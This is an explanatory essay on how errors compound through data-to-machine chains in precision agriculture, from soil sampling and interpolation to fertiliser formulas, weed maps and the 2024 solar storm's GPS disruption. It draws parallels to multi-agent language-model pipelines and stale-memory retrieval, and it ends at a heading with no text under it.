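# How errors compound when one AI system's output drives another's actions: lessons from precision agriculture

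## The chain from field data to machine, and why it resembles a chain of AI systems

In precision agriculture, a grower uses measurements to manage parts of a field separately. Its central technique is variable-rate application, in which a machine varies the rate of fertiliser, seed, lime or spray from place to place within the field. Farmers took it up around 1990, according to Ferguson and Hergert (2009), two soil specialists at the University of Nebraska. The technique depends on a chain of steps in which people and sensors collect data, software turns the data into a map, a model turns the map into input rates, and a machine applies the inputs at those rates.

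Many AI systems now work in chains of the same kind. One model's output becomes the next model's input, and the last model acts on what it receives, for example by sending an email or running a command. An error near the start affects the input to every later step, and it may shrink, stay the same or grow along the way. Agricultural researchers have studied the errors in their own chain for about three decades, and they have the advantage of being able to check results by sampling the soil and weighing the grain.

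### One fertiliser decision

Take an irrigated cornfield of 40 acres in Nebraska, whose grower wants to know how much nitrogen to apply and where.

The work starts with soil sampling. Alabama Extension, a public advisory service for farmers, recommends dividing a field into squares of 2.5 acres or less. In each square, someone pulls eight to twelve cores of soil and mixes them into one sample, and a laboratory returns one value for each property it tests. On 40 acres, 2.5-acre squares give 16 values per property. The mixing removes any record of how much the cores differed. *Field Soil Sampling Density for Variable Rate Fertilization* (Franzen and Peck, 1995) describes two 40-acre fields sampled every 82.5 feet, or at about 256 points per field, each autumn from 1989 to 1992, which is more sampling than any ordinary farm pays for.

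The measurements also differ in age. Ferguson and Hergert say a well-made map of soil organic matter stays useful for 10 to 20 years, and a phosphorus map for four to five. They advise against grid sampling for nitrate because nitrate levels change so much that the grower would have to repeat the sampling every year. The organic matter figures for the cornfield may therefore be ten years old, while the nitrate figures come from a few deep cores taken this spring. Yield records and images from drones or satellites help show where the field changes between sampling points.

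Next, mapping software fills the gaps between samples. Interpolation estimates the value at an unsampled spot from the samples around it, usually giving more weight to the nearer ones. Sharma, Vaddevolu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Rate Technology and Its Application in Precision Agriculture*, describe this method and a cruder one, in which every spot in a square gets that square's value. Both produce a map with no blanks. A spot ten feet from a soil core and a spot two hundred feet from the nearest one have the same colour if their estimates match, so a reader of the map cannot tell which estimate is based on a nearby sample. Some interpolation methods also calculate an error range for each spot, but the usual next step does not use it.

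That next step is a formula. Yang (2018), in *Field- and Season-Specific N Rate Recommendation for Corn Using Maize-N Program*, writes out the one that Nebraska has long used:

N rate = (35 + 1.2 × EY) − (8 × NO3 + 0.14 × EY × SOM + credits)

The rate is in pounds of nitrogen per acre. EY is the expected yield in bushels per acre, NO3 is the soil nitrate in parts per million, and SOM is the percentage of organic matter in the soil. The credits cover nitrogen from manure, irrigation water and earlier crops. Roughly, the first bracket is the nitrogen the crop will need and the second is what it will get without fertiliser. With an expected yield of 200 bushels, 5 parts per million of nitrate, 2% organic matter and no credits, the rate is 275 − 96, or 179 pounds per acre.

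Researchers fitted the formula to field trials from 1976–81 and 2002–04, and later added adjustments for prices and timing. According to Nebraska Extension (2024), on most fields in the state it comes within 30 pounds per acre of the economically optimal rate, the point at which one more pound of nitrogen no longer pays for itself. However, the formula outputs only the number 179, without the range of 149 to 209 that this margin implies.

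Software then writes the rates into a prescription map, the file that sets the machine's rate at each place in the field. AgGateway, a consortium of more than 240 companies, has worked on a common format for these files. Its 2015 working draft, *ADAPT*, lists a grid of cells or a set of shapes, the product, the unit, and a rate for each cell or shape. It also includes separate optional default rates for when a machine strays outside the field and when it loses its GPS signal. The format has places for dates and the people involved, but no dedicated place for a rate's error range. Climate FieldView's *Prescription Formats* (2017) sets simpler rules for seeding maps, with one non-negative number per zone and at most 100 zones.

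Cui (2026) points out in the statistics textbook *The Statistical Compass* that any dataset reaches an analyst with a "biography" of choices about instruments, units and cleaning, which a clean formula can hide. In the cornfield, most of the record of those choices is lost before the tractor starts.

In the cab, a display reads the file. John Deere's *Prescription Maps*, a help page for one such display, explains that the display automatically changes the target rate in each zone and switches sections of the machine off where the rate is zero. According to Virginia Cooperative Extension (2011), a sprayer's controller then calculates the flow needed in gallons per minute from the prescribed gallons per acre, the sprayer's width and its current ground speed. It opens or closes a valve until a flow meter shows that figure, typically within three to five seconds. The controller corrects errors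 in flow, but it has no measurement of soil or crop, so it will accurately deliver a prescribed rate that is wrong.

The last product of the chain is the as-applied record, the machine's log of the rates it reports having applied and where. MSU-Kellogg Farm's *2023 10.2-0-19.8-17s Application* (2023) is the log of a two-minute fertiliser job on a Michigan State University farm. Its summary gives an average of 199.8 pounds per acre against a target of 199.9, but the classes on its map range from about 161 to 230, variation that the average hides. Averages hide faults on planters too. John Deere logs the seed rate as an average over the rows in each motor's section, so one blocked row shows up as a somewhat lower figure for the whole section. Even a faultless record only compares the machine's work with its instructions, and whether the crop needed the prescribed rate can't be judged until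 harvest.

### Sensors instead of a map

The steps above make up map-based application. In sensor-based application, the machine measures the crop or soil and sets the rate as it drives, so it needs neither a map nor GPS. Sharma and colleagues give the example of the GreenSeeker, a sensor that shines red and infrared light on the plants and calculates a greenness index from the reflection. A microcontroller converts the index into a voltage that moves a valve. The sensor is mounted ahead of the nozzles, which gives the valve time to respond.

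The grower gives one strip of the field ample nitrogen as a reference. If that strip has a greenness reading of 0.6, a spot that reads 0.7 gets no fertiliser and a spot that reads 0.4 gets some. The amount depends on a rule relating greenness to nitrogen need, which someone has to develop for the crop and the region.

Sensor-based application avoids old soil tests and interpolation, but it still relies on a model to convert readings into fertiliser rates. That model can mistake a plant that is pale from disease for one that is short of nitrogen. There is also less chance for a person to notice something odd, because the machine applies fertiliser almost as soon as the sensor takes a reading, whereas a grower can study a prescription map for a week before spreading. Some arrangements fall in between, such as maps that an adviser redraws during the season from fresh images.

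### Words for errors in a chain

A component is a model, program or machine in a chain that has its own input and output. A handoff is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. A component is upstream of another if it comes earlier in the chain, and downstream if it comes later. For example, the interpolation software is upstream of the nitrogen formula, and the valve is downstream of the formula.

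Errors can be bias or noise. Bias is in the same direction every time. If a laboratory instrument reads nitrate 2 parts per million too high in every sample, the Nebraska formula cuts the rate by 16 pounds on every acre. Noise varies at random around zero, as when one set of cores happens to come from a rich patch and the next from a poor one. Taking more samples averages out much of the noise but does not reduce the bias.

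Gain is the factor by which a component multiplies an error that reaches it, so a gain above 1 amplifies the error and a gain below 1 reduces it. In the worked example, a nitrate reading 10% too high lowers the recommended rate by 4 pounds, or about 2%, a gain of roughly 0.2. An expected yield 10% too high raises the rate by 18 pounds, or about 10%, a gain close to 1. On a manured field with 3% organic matter and an 80-pound credit, the formula recommends only 71 pounds, and the same 10% error in yield raises that by 22%, a gain of more than 2. The error in pounds, however, is slightly smaller (about 16 against 18). A gain figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it applies to errors in percent or in pounds.

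### The same structure among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that takes steps towards a goal, using tools or messages from other agents. In a common arrangement, a researcher agent gathers documents, an analyst draws conclusions from them, a writer drafts a text, and a reviewer accepts the draft or sends it back. *ResearchPilot* (2026), a system for drafting literature reviews, runs four stages in a fixed order and specifies the format of each stage's input and output, much as a prescription format does for a spreader.

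An agent in such a chain may receive only the previous agent's output. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a chain of three agents that judge political claims. A Collector writes a neutral report on the claim, an Evaluator turns the report into an assessment, and a Decider labels the claim true, false or something in between. The Decider receives only the assessment and not the claim itself, just as the sprayer's controller never receives a soil test. *PARIS* (2026), another system for literature reviews, starts from the same problem: the stage that writes the synthesis cannot recover a paper that the search missed.

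Different people are also responsible for different steps on the farm. AgGateway's *Definitions of the Core Documents* assigns the recommendation to someone with the necessary expertise or licence, the work order to someone with authority over the job, and the work record to the operator or the machine. Many firms make the software for these documents, and their incompatible formats were the reason for creating a common data model. A chain of agents can likewise combine one company's model with another's search tool and a third's software for passing messages. In both settings, the last component may take an action that is hard to reverse.

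The two kinds of chain have also begun to merge. Sossou and Tanaka (2026), in *Proximal Soil Mapping in Precision Agriculture*, propose a farm chain made of five AI modules, from field photographs to fertiliser advice. The prediction module would flag weak estimates instead of passing overconfident ones downstream. The system is still mostly a plan, with a small prototype. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, put a language model into a working chain for winter wheat in England.

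In that system, a statistical model sets the season's nitrogen at sowing. When rain or machinery disrupts the plan, the grower describes the problem in ordinary language. Google's Gemini 3 Pro receives the current recommendation, the grower's message and a weather summary, and proposes new doses. Gemini does not receive the predicted yield curve behind the recommendation. Together, the new doses must not exceed the original total, and an agronomist reviews every proposal. This review is a gate, meaning a check at a handoff that can stop, correct or flag an output before the next component uses it.

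Of the 18 cases that Wang and colleagues logged in the 2025–26 season, 17 arose from practical constraints such as waterlogged soil. In the other, the language model had applied feed-wheat logic to a crop of milling wheat, which needs enough nitrogen to reach the protein content millers require. The cap on total nitrogen did not stop this mistake. It took an agronomist who knew what the wheat was for to catch it, and the team reversed it the same day. Eighteen cases are far too few to estimate an error rate.

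### What farming can and cannot teach about agents

The farming record is useful mainly because rates and yields are physical quantities, so researchers can check recommendations against measurements. They can find the right nitrogen rate for a field by laying out plots with, say, seven different rates, harvesting each one and seeing where extra fertiliser stopped paying for itself. They can then work out how much grain a wrong recommendation lost. They can also test one component at a time, by resampling a field densely to check a map or by setting out pans to catch what a spreader throws.

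Agronomists have also been testing their methods in field trials for a long time. Wang and colleagues could test their yield model against 53 seasons of one English wheat experiment and 43 of another. The original Nebraska formula is based on 81 site-years (a site-year is one field in one season), and Nebraska Extension reports more than 80 further site-years of trials with crop sensors between 2015 and 2021. Agent chains have no comparable record, and nobody can run an equivalent trial for much of what they produce, such as a market analysis or a policy brief.

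The comparison is weakest where the two chains pass along different kinds of information. Errors in a farm chain are mostly numerical, and a slightly wrong soil test usually leads to a slightly wrong rate. Agents pass free text, in which losing the word "not" can reverse the meaning, and there is no obvious unit for measuring the gain of such an error. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces most of the loss in its handoffs to another problem with text, agents summarising earlier summaries. Farm chains can also have non-numerical errors, such as loading the wrong field's map, and agents often handle numbers. *AgriWorld* (2026), which has a language model write and run code on farm data, warns that a small slip in units or coordinates can invalidate the conclusion.

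Free text also has an advantage, because an agent can include a warning such as "these soil tests are ten years old and I doubt the north corner", which a file with one number per zone cannot carry. Unlike a valve, the next agent can ask a question, look up the source or refuse the work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer agent reads a problem and a proposed solution without seeing the correct answer, and can return the solution for one revision with a written critique. Farm data cannot show how often agents use this freedom well, so that has to be tested by experiment.

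The other large difference is speed. A grower has days or weeks between steps to spot a mistake, but gets only one result a year, which also depends on that year's weather. Agents can run through a whole chain in minutes and repeat it thousands of times before anyone looks at the output. The same speed helps experimenters, who can rerun an agent chain from identical inputs with one handoff changed. Agronomists can't repeat a season this way because the weather differs each year.

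## Errors in the map: sampling, interpolation and detection

Mapping software has to estimate a value for every spot in the 40-acre cornfield from the 16 soil samples. It often uses inverse distance weighting, an average in which each sample's weight is usually proportional to one divided by the square of its distance from the spot. Suppose a spot is 100 feet from a sample with 10 parts per million of nitrate and 200 feet from a sample with 20. The nearer sample gets four times the weight, so the estimate from these two is (4 × 10 + 20) ÷ 5, or 12 parts per million.

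If the laboratory misreads the nearer sample as 14, the estimate becomes 15.2, so four-fifths of the laboratory's error carries over to a spot nobody sampled. The error also affects other spots around that sample, most strongly the closest ones, and on the map it looks just like a real rise in nitrate. Interpolation can also erase real features. An average is never higher than the highest number in it, so a rich patch between sampling points disappears.

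Kriging, the main alternative, uses the samples to estimate how quickly soil values diverge with distance, weights the samples accordingly, and gives an error range for each spot. *Towards Autonomous In-situ Soil Sampling and Mapping in Large-Scale Agricultural Environments* (2025) uses a related method to draw an uncertainty map beside each nutrient map. The uncertainty was nearly uniform over most of the field when the software treated each nutrient separately, but the uncertainty maps became much more detailed when it also used the correlations between nutrients. Sossou and Tanaka would also feed the uncertainty of each soil estimate into the kriging along with the estimate.

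### Errors in the soil values

Hoskinson, Rope and colleagues (2004), in *The Impact of Soil Sampling Errors on Variable Rate Fertilization*, traced errors in soil values through to the fertiliser recommendation. They studied two farm fields near the US government laboratory in Idaho where they worked. In the first field, they took about ten cores within three feet of each sampling point and mixed them. At 12 points, they divided the mixed soil into three bags, numbered so that the testing laboratory couldn't tell which bags belonged together. The three results often differed widely, and these differences came from the testing laboratory or from incomplete mixing.

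In the second field, a year later, the team repeated the whole procedure three times at each of 12 neighbouring points, so the results also depended on which cores they happened to pull. For 11 of the 17 soil properties, including nitrate, phosphorus, potassium and pH, results varied more between samples from the same point than between points.

For nitrate, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 5.53 among samples from the same point and 3.08 among the averages of the 12 points. Averaging three samples cuts the error variance to a third, or 1.84, so real differences in the soil account for only about 1.24 of the 3.08. On a map made from the usual single sample per point, error would make up about four-fifths of the variation in nitrate values and over 60% of the variation in potassium values. These are rough estimates from 12 points in one third of one field, and a larger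 area would probably contain more real variation.

Hoskinson and colleagues then put the values into DSS4Ag, their own program for calculating the most profitable mix of fertilisers at each place in a field. They ran it once with the lowest of the three readings for every property at every point, and once with the highest. The program recommended an average of 98 pounds of urea and 265 pounds of potash per acre with the low readings, and 40 pounds of urea and 4 pounds of potash with the high ones. The two recommendations differed by up to 138 pounds of urea and 895 pounds of potash per acre in some places, and by at least 57 and 242 pounds across half the area. The difference in cost was $34 per acre, two-thirds of it from potash.

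These figures are outer bounds. Random errors would almost never make every reading low at all 12 points, so the $34 overstates how much noise would change a fertiliser bill. The overstatement is smaller at a single point. If errors follow a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest of three readings is on average one and a half times the gap between two readings. But a laboratory bias could shift the readings at every point in the same direction. The study also did not test the recommendations by growing crops under both to see which was closer to right.

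Schut and Giller (2020), in *Soil-based, field-specific fertilizer recommendations are a pipe-dream*, calculated how far off a recommendation could be when it is based on a single mixed sample. Even with error estimates they considered conservative, the 90% interval ran from 86 to 186 kilograms per hectare for nitrogen, from 38 to 114 for potassium, and from 0 to 58 for phosphorus. The same soil test could therefore justify a large dose of phosphorus or none.

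Schut and Giller's conclusion covers only recommendations from one mixed sample, and more samples would narrow the intervals. However, they included differences between laboratories as well as errors within each one. For a farm that always uses the same laboratory, the difference between laboratories is a bias that extra samples would not remove.

### How far apart the samples are

Closer sampling also leaves smaller gaps to fill. *Efficacy and Economics of Different Soil Sampling Grid Sizes* (2025) compares five sampling grids in nine fields in the southeastern United States. The researchers sampled every field on each grid, taking one sample per 0.4, 1, 2, 3 or 4 hectares (a hectare is about 2.5 acres). They interpolated each set of samples by inverse distance weighting and turned the maps into prescriptions for lime, phosphorus and potassium. They also pooled all the samples from a field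 into one dense reference map, and counted a prescription as accurate wherever it matched the rate from that map.

Prescriptions from the 0.4-hectare grid were accurate on 84 to 89% of the area, depending on the nutrient. With a one-hectare grid, accuracy was 63% for phosphorus and 60% for potassium. One hectare is about the spacing in the cornfield and, according to Science Societies' *Soil variability and collecting a representative sample*, the most common grid size. Growers in the southeast usually take one sample every two hectares, and accuracy at that spacing was 50 to 70%. The maps had cells about nine metres wide, so each sample on a two-hectare grid represents roughly 240 cells.

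The comparison favours the densest grid because, given the spacing, more than half of the pooled samples would have come from it. The 84 to 89% is therefore partly a comparison of that grid with itself. The reference map also contains laboratory errors of the kind found in Idaho, so matching it doesn't prove that a rate was right for the crop.

In one of the nine fields, coarser grids hardly changed the total area assigned to each phosphorus rate, but they changed which places would receive each rate. Anyone who checked only the total fertiliser order would have noticed little. The best grid spacing also varied with the field and the nutrient. In a field where soil pH stayed between 6.0 and 6.4, lime prescriptions were more than 85% accurate even with two or three hectares per sample. In another field, a two-hectare grid gave over 80% accuracy for lime but 53% for phosphorus.

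A grower cannot tell in advance which kind of field this is, so the researchers recommend sampling most fields on a 0.4-hectare grid at least once. Moving from a two-hectare grid to a 0.4-hectare grid raised the total cost of sampling, analysis and materials by about 3% on average. However, the same paper cites Brouder and colleagues, who found sampling every hectare only 10% better than taking one mixed sample for the whole field. Lawrence (2020), in *Guiding soil sampling strategies using classical and spatial statistics*, compared the advice of public services across the United States with the research literature and found that recommendations on the number, depth and layout of samples still varied widely after decades of work.

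### Edges and positions

A map also needs an accurate boundary and accurate coordinates. Chan, Schueller, Miller and colleagues (2002), in *Error Sources on Yield-Based Fertilizer Variable Rate Application Maps*, fitted a model to approximate how the boundary, the interpolation method and GPS error affected the average error of a nitrogen map. The map was made from yield data for a 3.6-hectare block of Florida citrus. The boundary matters because yield is fruit per unit of area. If the boundary includes bare ground beyond the last trees, the same fruit is divided by a larger area, and the edge of the block looks less productive than it is.

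Position errors can come from timing as well as from GPS. On a combine harvester, grain takes several seconds to travel from the cutting head to the sensor, and the mapping software has to allow for this delay. If the delay setting is wrong by two seconds and the combine is moving at four miles an hour, the map places every reading about 12 feet from where the grain grew. The combine drives neighbouring passes in opposite directions, so their readings shift in opposite directions, and a straight boundary in the soil appears as a zigzag on the map.

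Software can smooth the zigzag away, but the readings remain in the wrong places. Alberta Agriculture's *Issues in Precision Farming* warns that it is hard to tell which areas of a yield map are wrong. It advises caution with any feature shorter than about 40 metres along the combine's track, and recommends comparing maps from several years. That comparison will expose random errors, but if the delay setting is wrong every year, the same false pattern will appear on each map. Delays also matter when a machine applies the fertiliser. Chan, Schueller and colleagues (2004), in *Error sources affecting variable rate application of nitrogen fertilizer*, modelled a hypothetical spreader and found that its response time mattered more than GPS accuracy.

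### One map, different uses

How accurate a map needs to be depends on what the next component does with it. Science Societies' *Understanding fertilizer recommendation foundations* advises growers to match their sampling to the scale of the decision. The standard deviation of nitrate at a single point in Idaho was about 2.4 parts per million. In a variable-rate plan that relies on individual samples, an error of that size changes the Nebraska formula's rate by 19 pounds per acre. If the grower instead averages all 16 of the cornfield's samples and spreads one rate over the whole field, random errors largely cancel, and the typical error falls to about 5 pounds per acre.

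Weed maps are made from photographs of the whole field, so there are no gaps to interpolate, and most of the error comes from failing to detect weeds. In *Can high resolution UAV-derived weed maps replace camera based targeted spray application?*, Adhikari and Pinto (2026) tested drone maps on a Montana field with no crop, on three dates between April and June 2025. Each time, they flew a drone at 65 feet and then drove a sprayer with its own weed-detecting camera across the field.

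Adhikari and Pinto tried three ways of finding weeds in the drone images. Picking out green in ordinary colour photographs missed 41 to 65% of the weeds that the sprayer's camera found, and a near-infrared method missed 48 to 74%. YOLO, a neural network they trained to spot weeds, missed 78 to 85%, although it was excellent at locating weed patches. Many of the missed weeds were between a coin and a golf ball in size and grew among old straw. Later in the season, tall weeds also hid smaller ones from the drone.

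The trial checked the drone map against the sprayer's camera, not a hand count. If the camera mistook straw for a weed, that would count as a miss by the drone map, and a weed that both overlooked would not count at all. A summary of related trials from Montana State University reports that spot spraying controlled weeds better over time at high sensitivity than at standard sensitivity. The number of weeds such a camera finds, and therefore the drone's miss rate, may depend on the camera's sensitivity setting.

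Suppose a YOLO map misses 80% of the weeds. If the next machine sprays only the exact spots on the map, the missed weeds survive. If it instead sprays a whole block of ground wherever the map shows at least one weed, a block with ten weeds has an 89% chance of being sprayed (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a block with a single weed has a 20% chance. The 89% figure assumes that each detection is independent. It is too high when all ten weeds are under the same straw, because they are then likely to be missed together.

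Other machines spray only where weed density exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 6 plants per square metre and the detector misses 80% of weeds, the machine would spray only where the real density exceeded 30. A grower could compensate by lowering the threshold if the miss rate were constant. In Montana, the camera's count was 4.5 to 6.7 times the YOLO count and 1.7 to 2.9 times the count from colour photographs. The first ratio varied slightly less in proportion to its size, so the YOLO count would have been a little easier to correct, even though YOLO missed the most weeds. Such a correction fixes the total count but cannot show where the missed weeds are.

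The effect of a threshold also depends on how finely the map divides the field. San Martín, Andújar and colleagues (2016), in *Weed Decision Threshold as a Key Factor for Herbicide Reductions*, photographed a plot of 41 by 10.5 metres in a Spanish cornfield in 1,148 small pieces and counted the weeds in every picture. They then simulated coarser aerial maps, in which each pixel held the average density of a larger square, and compared the resulting spray decisions with the original counts. These are their results for johnsongrass, a weed that grew in patches:

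| Pixel width | Threshold (plants per m²) | Area sprayed needlessly | Area wrongly left unsprayed | Herbicide saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 6 | 16.8% | 5.0% | 35.4% |
| 1.5 m | 12 | 11.7% | 5.5% | 61.9% |
| 9 m | 6 | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 9 m | 12 | 24.9% | 10.2% | 50% |

Johnsongrass averaged 12.9 plants per square metre over the plot. Averaging over nine-metre squares blended dense patches with nearly clean ground, which put every square above the spraying threshold of 6, so the simulated sprayer treated the whole plot and saved no herbicide. Raising the threshold to 12 on the same map saved half the herbicide, but a tenth of the plot went unsprayed despite having too many weeds. Total errors fell from 41.9% to 35.1%. For velvetleaf, which grew almost everywhere, the same change nearly doubled the errors, from 7.8% to 14.6%. These results come from one small, heavily infested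 plot, and San Martín and colleagues describe their two thresholds as arbitrary.

Neural detectors add another threshold. They give each possible weed a confidence score, and software discards any that score below a cut-off. *Benchmarking Object Detection and a Novel Self-Supervised Framework for Weed Detection* (2026) compares eight detectors on drone images of Palmer amaranth, a damaging weed in American soybeans. On a standard accuracy measure that reflects both missed plants and false alarms, three of the four YOLO models scored highest, at about 0.80, and RT-DETR scored lowest, at 0.73.

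The researchers then simulated a sprayer that treats a six-centimetre square at the centre of each detection. At a cut-off of 0.25, RT-DETR hit the most weeds, 79%. Averaged over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95, the Faster R-CNN detector hit the most, 66%, while the YOLO models hit only 48 to 50%. This average is lower for detectors that assign low confidence scores, even though an operator could compensate by choosing a lower cut-off. Still, a buyer who relied only on the accuracy score would have ranked RT-DETR last and had no reason to adjust the cut-off on a YOLO model.

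*Integrating UAV-based multispectral imagery and machine learning to classify glyphosate-resistant palmer amaranth* reports a classifier that was 99% accurate on drone images from a Louisiana soybean field, but the weed cover on its maps correlated only moderately with weed density on the ground. One large plant can cover as much soil as a dozen seedlings, so a map can classify almost every pixel correctly and still cause errors in a sprayer whose threshold is set in plants per square metre.

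Needless spraying wastes herbicide, whereas a missed patch produces seed that can add to the weeds for years. San Martín and colleagues cite research concluding that no herbicide-resistant Palmer amaranth should be left alive. None of the Montana drone maps would be good enough to guide a spot sprayer against such a weed, but even the YOLO map could help a grower decide which part of the field to walk first.

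## Old data treated as current

Even a perfect map describes a field only as it was on the day of measurement. By the time a machine uses the map, the field may have changed, as when spring rain washes nitrate out of the soil. A pattern from past years may persist in some parts of the field but not in others. A machine may also have stored a wrong value that nobody noticed until a later job relied on it.

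### Yield patterns that hold in some places

Growers often use old yield maps to divide a field into zones with different input rates, which makes sense only if the good parts of the field stay good. Bunselmeyer and Lauer (2013), in *Can yield maps predict future yields?*, checked this with 26 years of harvests from small plots in Wisconsin. Corn yields varied more between years on the same plot (a standard deviation of 42 to 44 bushels per acre) than between plots in the same year (11 to 15). On soil with 2% organic matter, a 42-bushel error in expected yield changes the Nebraska formula's nitrogen rate by about 39 pounds per acre, while a 12-bushel error changes it by about 11.

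The plots' ranking changed from year to year, as well as their yields. Of four plots that grew corn every year, the one that yielded the most in 2003, by 17 bushels, yielded the least in 2004. Large swings in yield alone wouldn't make a yield map useless, because a drought could take 40 bushels off every plot and leave their ranking the same. In seven of the study's eight combinations of crop, rotation and tillage, it took 16 to 20 years for the same plots to come out consistently high or low. But Bunselmeyer and Lauer describe the field as uniform, so there was little pattern to find. A field with hills and hollows might show one sooner.

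Maestrini and Basso (2021), in *Subfield crop yields and temporal stability in thousands of US Midwest fields*, studied a much wider range of land, 768 fields in eight states. They report 5,520 yield maps, but their breakdown by crop adds up to 2,633. The typical field had only three years of maps. They divided each field into 30-metre squares and rescaled every map to show how each square compared with the rest of the field that year, which removes the effect of good and bad years.

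They then tried two definitions of an unstable square. Under one, a square is unstable if its rescaled yield varies between years by more than about 0.8 standard deviations. Under the other, it is unstable if it falls in the bottom 35% of the field in at least one year and in the top 35% in another. On average, the definitions classed 32% and 41% of a field as unstable, but only 22% was unstable under both. The choice of definition therefore changed the classification of more than a quarter of the average field.

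Maestrini and Basso tested whether maps from different years agree, not whether old maps predict later yields. They used the 129 fields with at least six years of data. They split each field's years into two sets in every possible way, classified the squares from each set, and called a square uncertain if disagreement was the most common result. Under the standard-deviation definition, 55% of squares were uncertain with six years of data and 50% with twelve. A map made from all the years would probably do somewhat better, since each map in the test used only some of them. On the other hand, Maestrini and Basso had chosen their cut-offs to make the maps agree as much as possible.

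The unstable share also depended on how much summer rainfall varied. In fields without irrigation, their model estimated it at about 20% where a field's wettest and driest recorded summers differed by 100 millimetres of rain, and at 50% where they differed by 300. This is probably because hollows flood in wet years and hold useful moisture in dry ones. A grower whose maps all come from dry summers could therefore mistake a hollow for reliably good land.

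### The solar storm of May 2024

Many planters steer by satellite positioning with real-time kinematic (RTK) corrections. A base station at a known location measures the error in the satellite signals and broadcasts a correction, which brings the tractor's position error below an inch. The tractor's computer can save where it planted, so later machines can follow the rows.

On 10 May 2024, in the middle of corn planting, solar eruptions caused the strongest geomagnetic storm in about 20 years. Particles from the storm knocked electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and these electrons distorted the satellite signals (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*). The first reports of trouble came from North Dakota at about three in the afternoon. Farms reported about four hours of poor positioning that day and lingering effects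 over the next two days. Some positions were reportedly ten feet away from stored guidance lines (Strip-Till Farmer, 2024).

Precision Farming Dealer published the text messages sent to customers by LandMark Implement, a John Deere dealer with 20 stores in Nebraska and Kansas. At 5 p.m. on Friday, LandMark reported problems across its whole area and had no solution. At 6:30 it advised farmers to turn off RTK and rely on less precise satellite corrections, because the storm had corrupted the corrections that the base stations were broadcasting. By Saturday morning it believed the satellite corrections were badly affected too.

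The Saturday message also described a 10-inch gap between neighbouring passes of the planter while the receiver showed a position dilution of precision of 1.1, which normally indicates good accuracy. This value depends on how well the satellites are spread across the sky, which the storm had not changed, so checking the display would not have alerted an operator to the position error.

John Deere's AutoPath software uses stored data from earlier work to create guidance lines for later jobs such as spraying and harvesting, according to Agriculture Dive. LandMark warned that it expected rows planted during the storm not to match those lines. It thought AutoPath would be difficult or impossible to use in those fields because the errors were probably inconsistent. If every row had been eight inches too far east, an operator could have moved all the lines by eight inches, but no single shift corrects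 errors that change from pass to pass.

Newer receivers performed better, although accounts differ on how much. In John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm*, a product manager says the latest models discard disturbed signals and keep their sub-inch accuracy. LandMark told its customers that these models had lost accuracy too.

Some farmers had correct stored lines but were getting wrong new positions. In strip-tillage, a machine tills narrow strips that the planter must later follow. Agriculture Dive quotes a strip-till farmer who needed one-inch accuracy and couldn't get it. Replacing the stored lines with Friday's readings because the readings were newer would have destroyed good data.

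Farmers could stop or carry on, and the Kansas State University economist Terry Griffin suggests in DTN Progressive Farmer's *Manage Effects of Solar Storms* (2024) that some kept planting and accepted crooked rows. Peanut growers who do this take a particular risk, because months later they follow the recorded planting path to dig up a crop they cannot see. Griffin told Dobrijevic, for *How the sun threatens your nuts*, that at least 11% of the peanuts stay in the ground without accurate guidance.

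The widely reported losses come from farmers who stopped planting. Farm Progress (2024) gave an early estimate of $500 million, and MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* later reported more than a billion. Griffin and colleagues estimated that corn farmers lost between $69.6 million and $1.7 billion by planting late. They assumed that a four-hour outage delayed 64 to 85 acres per affected farm by one to three weeks, which would cut yields on those acres by 4 to 24%. Nobody knows how many farms had vulnerable equipment, so they ran the calculation for 25% and 75% of farms with satellite guidance.

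The figure of about $1 billion probably comes from the middle case on a poster by Griffin, which gives losses of $282 million, $988 million and $1,695 million for three lengths of delay, with 75% of those farms affected in each case. The calculation leaves out crooked rows and wrong guidance lines, so it doesn't measure the cost of the bad records.

### What a timestamp can and cannot do

A timestamp shows how old data is only if it gives the date of measurement. If software creates a prescription map today from ten-year-old soil tests, the map has only today's date unless someone also stores the sampling date. Even a correct sampling date doesn't show whether the soil has changed since then or whether the measurement was right.

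Language-model agents have a similar problem with stored facts. Suppose an agent has stored a sentence saying that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one saying that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both match the question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) is a test built from 892 real facts that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. On the 468 facts with reported results, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

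Taking the two closest matches and choosing the newer one raised the share of correct first results from 46% to 92.5%. When Murshed shuffled the dates, the share fell to 48.4%. Even with correct dates, it was only 53% for facts with three or more versions, because the latest version was often not among the two closest matches.

Dates also helped the next component, a language model. Murshed gave the search results to Qwen2.5 14B and asked it the same questions. Its accuracy was 33% with the newer-first results but no dates, and 96% when the year appeared beside each fact. The score without dates was low because the model usually received the old version of a fact alongside the new one. These results show timestamps at their best, since the newest statement was always true in the basic test.

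Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested what happens when the newest statement is false. In one of their scenarios, an authoritative calendar entry lists a meeting in Room B, while a note in the agent's memory lists it in Room A. They ran 150 such scenarios on four small Qwen3 models. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain outdated note, while the smallest did so 19% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran then varied the note's date, label, source and position. Dating the note later than the calendar entry, even by one day, made the largest model 56 percentage points more likely to follow it, and the smallest 26 points.

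The larger models also read dates more accurately, which may be why a false date affected them more. Preferring the newer of two records is usually sensible, but here the date was wrong. Much larger models might handle the conflict better, though they would still need evidence other than the date. In this test, the jump at one day disappeared when the note was clearly labeled as a note.

### Agents that act on old memories

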